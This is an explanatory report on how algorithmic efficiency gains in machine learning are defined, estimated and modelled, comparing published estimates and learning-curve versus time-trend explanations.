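# Models of algorithmic efficiency progress in machine learning and how to test them

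## What is algorithmic efficiency, and what must a model of its progress explain?

Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning measures how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level of performance. It has risen fast since deep learning took off around 2012. Researchers find better network designs, training procedures and data, so a result that once needed a large training run later needs only a small one. Several models of this progress fit past data about equally well, but their predictions differ considerably.

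### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, which learns to predict the next token (fragment of text), a rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold used in some AI regulation, takes about 800,000 times as much compute.

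A scaling law is a regular relation between resources and performance. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly and low when it predicts well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a law of this form:

L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from finite model size and finite data. If a developer increases both in balance, the loss above L₀ falls as a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts it by 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11 per cent. Returns diminish predictably, so developers can use a series of small runs to estimate the loss of a large one.

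### A curve that shifts left by a factor of three

A scaling law holds for one set of methods, and new methods have a new curve. On a graph of performance score against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, last year's methods might follow a line that rises ten points for every tenfold increase in compute. If this year's methods reach each score with a third of the compute, the whole line shifts to the left.

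| Performance score | Compute needed, last year's methods | Compute needed, this year's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 60 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 64.8 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 70 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

In every row, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of three, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capabilities.

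In the same table, a developer using 10²⁵ FLOP scored 60 last year and scores 64.8 now. Reaching 64.8 with last year's methods would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This larger figure is the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In a 2020 analysis for OpenAI, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown compared it to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Like inflation-adjusted prices, effective compute is meaningful only relative to a base year.

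Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies use such curves to work out their own gains, by finding how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match the new model's performance and dividing that by the compute the new model used. If last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP and the new model used 3 × 10²⁵, for example, the gain is about three.

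*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the shifted curve both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute. The two are usually equivalent, but distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is an exception. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute. At fixed performance, that is a more than thirtyfold gain. But the teacher has to be trained first, and distillation does not let a developer with the teacher's compute budget exceed the teacher's capabilities.

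The definition also counts only the final training run, not the failed experiments before it. It can't measure progress the first time anyone reaches a new capability, because there is no earlier run to compare with. Hernandez and Brown thought that such firsts generally represent more conceptual progress than the later savings do. The definition does include some gains that aren't algorithmic, such as those from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public model recipes and public datasets, and attributed a 12-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025 to the data and a 3.7-fold gain to the recipes. The contribution of data is one reason some authors prefer the term "software progress".

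The curve can also become steeper instead of sliding sideways, in which case the efficiency gain varies with scale. Such a change is a scale-dependent innovation. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

### Training, inference and sample efficiency

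So far efficiency has meant training efficiency. Inference efficiency concerns how much computation a finished model needs to run, and sample efficiency concerns how many examples a system needs to learn from. An estimate of one does not apply to the others, and developers often give up some of one to gain more of another.

Suppose a model of half the usual size performs as well as the full-sized one if it trains on three times the data. By the 6ND rule, its training compute rises by half, while the compute needed to run it, which is roughly proportional to size, falls by half. A company that expects to serve hundreds of millions of users will accept the extra training compute, which makes its training efficiency look worse. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models can train on up to 100 times the data that would be best if only training compute mattered. Sample efficiency can also change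 separately from training efficiency. A method that does ten times the arithmetic on each example may learn from fewer examples and still need more compute to train.

Training and running a model have become more efficient at similar rates on at least one task. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, while the compute needed to run such a network fell by a factor of 18 in five. For systems that learn games and simulated movement by trial and error, Ho and colleagues cite a separate study in which sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, depending on the domain and the performance threshold.

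The difference between training and inference efficiency matters most when AI systems do research themselves. Better inference efficiency lets a company run more copies of a model on the same chips, whereas better training efficiency lets it build a more capable model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" differently from the table above, to mean the AI research input that a stock of chips supplies at the current level of efficiency.

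The performance measure further limits what an efficiency estimate covers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss (or perplexity, which is the same information in another unit) as a common yardstick for AI developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared Anthropic's figures in reply and pointed out that loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. An efficiency estimate based on loss therefore applies to pretraining and could be far off for training as a whole.

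### Stocks, flows, log points and elasticities

Algorithmic efficiency is a stock, because it has a level that carries over from one date to the next. Each month's improvements are a flow that adds to it. Research can also be measured as a flow or a stock. A laboratory that has employed 100 researchers for three years has a research effort (E) of 100 researcher-years per year, which is a flow, and a cumulative effort (S) of 300 researcher-years, which is a stock. If nobody joins or leaves, E stays flat while S rises to 400, 500 and 600 over the next three years. The annual growth rate of S still falls, from 33 to 25 to 20 per cent.

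Efficiency gains multiply, so they are easier to handle as logarithms. Growth in log points is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so doubling is 0.69, tripling is 1.10, and a tenfold rise is 2.30. Log points add up across years and across causes. If training compute quadruples in a year (1.39) while efficiency triples (1.10), effective compute grows by about 2.5 log points, or twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. The logarithm of 700 is 6.55, and dividing by seven years gives an average of 0.94 log points a year, or a yearly factor of about two and a half.

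An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to staff, one per cent more staff yields about half a per cent more output. Doubling the staff yields 41 per cent more, since 2 to the power 0.5 is 1.41. The elasticity is the slope when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

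### Four explanations

A model of efficiency progress must explain a long period of steady improvement and, probably, a recent acceleration. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when training runs get bigger, so this is not yet a measurement of efficiency, but it would be hard to reconcile with a model that assumes a constant rate of progress.

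There are four main candidates:

- Calendar time: efficiency rises by a constant factor each year, as in the equations that Ho and colleagues fit to their data.
- Cumulative effort: efficiency is a power of all the research effort spent so far, A ∝ S^b, which is a learning curve.
- Rising difficulty: the growth rate of efficiency depends on current effort divided by a difficulty that climbs as efficiency climbs, in symbols E^λ/A^β.
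- Training scale: efficiency rises as a by-product of larger training runs, because a few innovations pay off more the more compute a developer spends.

The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and β sets how quickly difficulty rises.

The candidate models' predictions diverge once research effort stops growing. Suppose that for a long time efficiency has tripled every year while effort doubled every year. Effort then stays constant, with the same researchers using the same amount of compute for experiments each year. All the rows below start from an efficiency of 1 and fit this history.

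| Explanation | Efficiency after 1 year of flat effort | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 3 | 243 |
| Cumulative effort | 2.3 | 11 |
| Rising difficulty, with λ = 0.5 | 2.6 | 24 |
| Training scale, runs keep growing | 3 | 243 |
| Training scale, runs stop growing too | 1 | 1 |

If calendar time drives progress, the rate of progress does not change. Under the learning curve, progress continues but slows, because each year adds the same amount to an ever larger S. Rising difficulty also slows progress, but by less in this example. With λ at 0.5, past doublings of effort contributed less than they seemed to, so difficulty must have risen more slowly to produce the same record. When λ is 1, the equation integrates to the learning curve and gives identical numbers.

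Under the training-scale explanation, short-run progress depends heavily on buying chips and hardly at all on research effort. The main source for this view is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Its extrapolated estimates attribute 88 per cent of the gains it studied, measured in logarithms, to two scale-dependent innovations. Over the same period, the compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. The bottom row shows the extreme version of this explanation, in which nobody finds anything new.

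Forecasters, regulators and AI companies all need to know which explanation is closest to the truth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so its projections include a slowdown that a forecaster who simply extends a trend in time will miss. Limits on compute, which Barnett (2025) describes as a central lever of AI governance, weaken as efficiency rises. If efficiency triples yearly, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP will, after two years, permit models that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the cap was set. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the company's models that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and said that it now favours a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*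 (2026). If larger training runs cause most of the efficiency gains, though, a cap on compute would also slow the gains that weaken it. AI research by AI systems is already a practical matter at Anthropic, which was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to an outside analysis that AP (2026) reported in November. Once AI does the research, research effort grows with efficiency. Under the learning curve or rising difficulty, progress can then keep accelerating if the returns to research are high enough. If progress depends on training scale, a company could run any number of AI researchers and still have to wait for more chips.

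## How fast has efficiency improved, and how is that measured?

Most published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains in language models range from threefold to twentyfold per year, with error bars that are wider still. Almost all are observational. Researchers collect models that companies have already released, record each model's training compute, performance and release date, and estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. Epoch AI attributes the wide error bars mainly to a shortage of data, because outsiders often don't know a model's training compute and few performance measures stay useful for long.

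### Fixing the performance and tracking the compute

The simpler method is to choose a level of performance, find the first model that reached it, and then find each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. On a graph of these models' compute (on a logarithmic scale) against release date, the steepness of the downward line through the points gives the rate of progress. For example, if the compute needed fell from 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of 2023 to 10²³ at the start of 2025, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or by a factor of 3.2 a year.

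Hernandez and Brown used this method in 2020. Their 44-fold gain in seven years, for image classifiers as accurate as AlexNet, works out at a factor of 1.7 a year. A different accuracy would have given them a different answer, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed by repeating the calculation at several thresholds:

| Accuracy threshold | Time for the compute needed to halve | Implied yearly factor |
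|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9 |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000 |

The rate in the last row is implausible. The best models of the day scored about that high, so the line presumably covers very little time, and a modest difference between two models becomes an enormous yearly rate. The same artefact occurs with language models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives 5¹², or roughly 240 million.

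### Fitting performance to compute and date

The other method uses all the models at once. The researcher fits an equation that links performance to compute and date, then reads off the rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu preferred this method for image classifiers. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* gives their result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5 (80 per cent interval 1.8 to 6). At that rate, the compute needed for a given performance halves every nine months. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI's summary of the same work, attributes about 45 per cent of the progress in image classification to better algorithms, another 45 per cent to more compute and 10 per cent to more data.

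For language models, Ho and colleagues took the scaling law from the previous section and let parameters and data become more productive over time:

L = L₀ + a/(N·e^(gt))^p + b/(D·e^(ht))^q

At t years after a reference date, a model with N parameters performs as if it had N·e^(gt) of them, and an amount D of training data works as if it were D·e^(ht). A developer can therefore shrink N at rate g and D at rate h without changing the loss. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so it falls at rate g + h. Ho and colleagues found a threefold yearly gain for 2012 to 2023, which means that g + h is about 1.1 log points per year. Epoch AI recalculated the 95 per cent interval for the yearly gain on updated data, and it runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

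Recent models are hard to compare by loss, because companies seldom publish it, or by any single benchmark, because new models reach the top of the scale within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent. Fitting this function to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gives a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

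The paper's simplest regression then relates capability to training compute C and release date t:

capability = k ln C + bt

The coefficient k is the gain in capability per unit increase in the log of compute, ln C, and b is the yearly gain at fixed compute. If a model matches one released a year earlier, then k ln C₁ + bt = k ln C₂ + b(t + 1), where C₁ and C₂ are the compute used by the earlier and later models. This gives ln(C₁/C₂) = b/k, so the compute needed has fallen by a factor of e^(b/k). Ordinary least squares gives b = 0.37 and a yearly factor of about 20, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 40. The corresponding value of k is about 0.12.

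Compute and date rise together, which makes it hard for the regression to separate their effects. For their main estimate, the researchers therefore took k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. They used three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The values of k were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168. With k fixed, each model's capability and compute determine its b, and among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Across the three families, the intervals for this factor range from 1 to 50.

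A rough calculation shows how much depends on k. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year on this scale. Suppose training compute grew fivefold a year, the rate that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the most compute-intensive models. Effective compute must then have grown by e^(0.55/k), and dividing by five leaves the gain in efficiency:

| k | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly growth in efficiency |
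|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1 only) | 98-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.168 (average of three families) | 26-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 0.22 (slope across all models, whatever their recipe) | 12-fold | 2.4-fold |

The same history of capability and compute is consistent with efficiency estimates from 2.4 to 20. Cunningham and colleagues compare these estimates to total factor productivity in economics, which is the growth not explained by capital and labour. Any error in the estimated contribution of compute therefore becomes an error in the efficiency estimate. The regression also treats k as constant, which is wrong if some innovations help more at larger scale.

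### Estimates since 2025

Most efficiency estimates since Ho and colleagues' threefold figure have been higher. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is also threefold, with an interval of 2 to 40. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains at AI companies.

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher applied the first method to models released between 2023 and 2025, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, to measure performance and Epoch AI's database for compute. Scher drew a separate line for each threshold on the index, in steps of five points. The slopes ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. A weighted average,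 which used subjective weights that favoured thresholds with more data, was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher's final estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it, and took about a tenth of the compute to train, which is a rate of roughly 40-fold a year. However, the newer model was more expensive to run on the same questions because it reasons at length before answering, so some of the apparent saving in training had moved to inference.

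Efficiency gains can also be estimated from prices. *Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. It estimated an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year by looking only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins from distorting the comparison, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. Prices per token have fallen much faster, by a median of 37-fold a year in Scher's data, but newer models often use many more tokens per answer.

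*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this threefold figure with Amodei's guess and Ho and colleagues' estimate, and all three imply halving times of six to eight months. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, whereas *Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models that pass a given set of tests, and the two could easily have differed. Prices have kept falling in 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a finding that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology.

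Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both the 2024 estimate and *A Rosetta Stone*, later wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that his personal best guess was a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This estimate counts all training compute, including what companies use after pretraining.

| Source | Models and method | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, fixed accuracy | 1.7 | none given |
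| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, statistical model | 2.5 | 1.8–6 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, loss, statistical model | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Language models, statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmarks, k from model families | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| The same | Benchmarks, least squares | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
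| The same | Benchmarks, fixed capability | 10 (median) | 2–400 (range) |
| Scher | Benchmarks, fixed capability | 16 (median), 60 (weighted) | overall view 20, 2–200 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference prices, less hardware | 3 | none given |
| Anson Ho's best guess | Judgement, all training compute | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

After five years, efficiency that grows tenfold a year is about 400 times higher than efficiency that grows threefold a year, which is a large enough difference to change conclusions. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI-driven research and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether this acceleration occurs, more than all the other parameters together.

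### Catch-up and frontier progress

Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Scher's figures are for catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after one developer has reached it. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements raise the best achievable performance for a given amount of compute. Estimating it requires a counterfactual, such as how well the methods of 2023 would have done with the compute of 2025. Researchers usually estimate this by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating the scaling curve.

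Catch-up is probably the faster of the two. A follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows from the start that the goal is attainable. Sometimes the leader also wasted compute. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, objected to Scher's result because, in Shah's view, the developers of Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so the next model could easily look efficient. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and Shah withdrew the claim that they drove the result. Shah still thought the method overstated catch-up, but agreed that threefold was too low.

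Scher and Shah disagreed less than it seemed from their argument. Both forecast how far the training compute needed to match one particular DeepSeek model would fall over a year. Scher's central forecast was a 20-fold reduction and Shah's was about 13-fold.

Which rate to use depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to know when a small company will be able to reproduce today's best model needs the catch-up rate. Someone estimating the returns to research at a leading laboratory needs the frontier rate, and would overstate those returns by using Scher's 60. *A Rosetta Stone* is closer to a frontier estimate. It finds a sixfold gain a year when it follows the most capable models at each date, and about a ninefold gain when it follows the models with the highest b.

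### Unknown compute, post-training and worn-out benchmarks

Errors in the compute figures do not cancel out under the first method, because it always selects the model that used the least compute at a given level of performance. An error that understates a model's compute can set a new record, while one that overstates it usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an improvement of about 200-fold a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models, including one from Qwen. Missing models also affect the result. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level of performance earlier, and plausibly with less compute, but Scher left it out because he had no good compute estimate for it. Including it would have made the line start lower and fall less steeply.

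Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's clarification that its figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the year's models includes reinforcement learning. An analyst who assumed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁶ would underestimate its efficiency by a factor of three.

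Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, is a further source of error. Ho and colleagues' loss-based estimate leaves it out. Benchmark-based estimates include its effect on performance but usually not its compute, so they count the whole gain as efficiency. Scher thinks this matters little for 2023 to 2025, believing that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models, with Grok 4 among the exceptions. It must matter more as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when EU officials drafted the AI Act, but no longer does.

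There are few direct estimates of efficiency gains from post-training. Epoch AI lists a one-time gain of roughly tenfold from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. It also lists an estimate in Anthropic's safety policy of a threefold gain per year, but Anthropic called that estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

Distillation raises a similar accounting problem, since the student's total omits the compute used to train the teacher. *A Rosetta Stone* excludes models known to be distilled. Including them lowers the estimate only from sixfold to about fivefold, which suggests that the choice has a limited effect, although companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Scher includes distilled models on principle, which seems right for measuring catch-up, because a follower can use existing models.

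The choice of benchmarks also distorts the estimates. Scher's index gives a lot of weight to tasks where a model acts as an agent using software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for that in 2023. Old models therefore score badly on it, which makes later progress look faster. Developers may also train specifically for well-known tests. *A Rosetta Stone* checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 higher on the reported ones, equivalent to about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

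Loss avoids some of these problems. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a recent acceleration in OpenAI's loss, but turning that into an efficiency estimate requires knowing each model's training compute.

### Laboratories with different levels of efficiency

Ho and colleagues' equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, which implies that a university group and the best-funded company are equally efficient in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is plainly false and can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

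The argument is easiest to follow with data alone, leaving out model size and irreducible loss. The equation then becomes:

ln L = ln b − q ln D − qht

The regression estimates q from the effect of more data and qh from the effect of time, then divides the second by the first to get h, the rate of progress. If laboratories differ, and ε is a laboratory's algorithmic advantage over its rivals, the true equation has an extra term, −qε, which the regression omits. When laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, so it overestimates q and underestimates h. When they use less data, because they need less to compete, the estimate of q is too low and the estimate of h too high.

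Whitfill isn't sure which pattern is more common, but has one piece of evidence for the second. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed and vary the data give a q of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. If the whole difference were selection bias, their rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Dividing their 1.1 log points a year by nine gives 0.12, which means efficiency would have grown by about 13 per cent a year instead of tripling.

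That is a very large correction to base on one comparison, and Whitfill calls it a first pass. Ho and colleagues attribute the low value of q to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill's simulations are a better guide to the effect of a moderate correlation. With a true rate of 45 per cent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and unobserved efficiency lowers the estimate to 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 93 per cent. These figures also depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

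*A Rosetta Stone* takes k from model families, which removes this bias from k because one developer trains every model in a family with the same recipe. This method also lets each model have its own level of efficiency. However, k is then estimated from only twelve models in three families, and the families' slopes differ enough to change the answer from fourfold to twentyfold.

Ho concedes that Whitfill's criticism could be devastating for the 2024 estimate, but still believes that efficiency grows several-fold a year, partly because different approaches all show rapid growth. Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all of those approaches, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Ho also cites individual cases, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute. Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain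 of two- to fivefold a year from this comparison. Because the compute is equal, the higher score must come from something else. But converting the improvement in score into a saving in compute requires an estimate of how scores rise with compute, and the estimate used here is based on a handful of GPT models that OpenAI trained with different recipes.

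## Do efficiency gains follow a learning curve?

Every estimate in the previous section was a rate per year. A learning curve instead relates progress to cumulative effort. Efficiency rises by a fixed proportion each time that effort doubles, however long the doubling takes. Learning curves fit the history of many manufactured goods, but simple time trends do too, and it has been hard to tell which model is right.

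In this section, a learning curve describes how methods improve as researchers learn. Engineers also use the term for a plot of a training run's loss against the number of steps, and some researchers use it for scaling laws. In both of those uses, a model learns while the methods stay fixed. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, warns that calling a curve exponential or a power law without specifying the horizontal axis means nothing.

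### Wright's law, Moore's law and Sahal's identity

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction with every doubling of the number built. Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, is

y = B·x^(−w)

where y is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative output, and B and w are constants. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), which engineers call the progress ratio. A typical w of 0.32 gives a ratio of 0.8. If the 100th aircraft takes 1,000 hours of labour, the 200th takes 800, the 400th takes 640 and the 800th takes 512. Each further saving of 20 per cent requires twice as many aircraft as the last one did.

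To apply Wright's law to algorithms, we replace cost with the compute needed, 1/A, and cumulative output with cumulative effort, S. The law then becomes the learning curve from the first section, A ∝ S^b.

The rival law depends only on the date. It generalises Gordon Moore's observation about the number of transistors on a chip:

y = B·e^(−mt)

In one model, cost falls by the same percentage every year, no matter how much anyone produces. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) applies a version of this model to AI, with a baseline in which efficiency doubles every two years, but cautions that no single rate governs the whole field.

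Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws coincide when output grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative output is x = X·e^(gt), where X is its starting value and g its growth rate. Then t = ln(x/X)/g, and substituting this into Moore's law makes cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. For example, the price of solar modules fell by 0.121 log points a year over four decades, while cumulative production rose by 0.318. The identity gives w = 0.121/0.318 = 0.38, the same value as a direct fit of Wright's law. This exponent means that the price falls by 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production.

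The identity also means that an exponent can be large for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) fitted Wright's law to milk production and got a w of 2.6, which implies that costs fall by 83 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. But cumulative production grew so slowly that it would take about a century to double. Costs fell by about 2 per cent a year, and dividing that rate by the much slower growth in cumulative production gives a large exponent. Although the exponent is about eight times the one for aircraft building, much of the improvement probably came from something other than experience in producing milk.

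### Forecasting contests between the laws

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested the laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar panels and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For each past year, they fitted each law to the data up to that year and forecast the costs that followed. This produced 37,745 forecast errors for five laws.

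Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind and the difference between them on the edge of statistical significance. Their fitted error curves imply that a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of nearly 3, whichever law is used. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. The test also favored Wright's law somewhat, because its forecasts were scored using actual cumulative output, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess.

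They had started with a sixth law, in which cost depends on both time and cumulative output. It fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on new data, so they dropped it. Putting both variables into one regression may therefore not settle the question for AI either, because date and compute rise together, just as time and cumulative output do.

Lafond and colleagues worked out how large the errors should be. Their method extends Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, which treated Moore's law as a random walk with a steady drift. For Wright's law, they assumed that each year's change in log cost is w times the change in log experience, plus noise. If the forecaster estimates w from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

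σ²·[τ + (τ²/m)·r_f²/(v + r_p²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, r_p and r_f are the average growth rates of experience in the past and in the forecast period, and v is the variance of past growth. The term τ comes from future shocks, and the rest comes from not knowing w exactly. If experience always grows at the same rate, v is zero and r_f equals r_p, so the bracket reduces to τ + τ²/m and the expected error is the same as for Moore's law.

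Wright's law can do better only if experience grows unevenly, because uneven growth makes w easier to estimate. Even then the advantage is modest. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the bracket equals 30 under steady growth. It would still be 20 if past growth varied so much that its standard deviation equalled its mean.

Such variation is rare because adding up production over many years smooths it. A formula from Lafond and colleagues implies that if production growth averages 10 per cent a year and swings by 20 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production swings by only about 4.5 points. In their tests on 51 technologies, using six years of data at a time, forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Those from Wright's law were slightly more accurate.

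Some studies favor one law over the other. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Alberth in which the experience curve did much better, and work by Magee and others that favors Moore's law. Magee's group measured experience by patents, and found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where patenting had not grown exponentially. Both laws can also underestimate how fast costs will fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a comparison of expert forecasts, Moore's law and Wright's law for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to do so.

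The nearest equivalent for AI, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested only curves in time. It fitted several shapes of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. That counts against a constant-rate Moore's law, at least for capabilities, but it favours Wright's law only if effort accelerated too.

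### Why trial and error produces a power law

The best-known explanation for power-law learning curves is random search. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, supposed that workers try new techniques at random from a fixed set of possibilities and keep any that lower the cost.

Suppose each trial produces a technique whose cost is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected cost of the best technique after t trials is 1/(1 + t), so it is 0.1 after 9 trials and 0.01 after 99. When the lowest cost so far is 0.1, a new trial has a one in ten chance of beating it, and a trial that does beat it has an average cost of 0.05. At that cost, the next trial has a one in twenty chance of improving on it. Each improvement therefore roughly halves the cost but takes about twice as many trials as the one before, so the expected cost follows a power law with w = 1.

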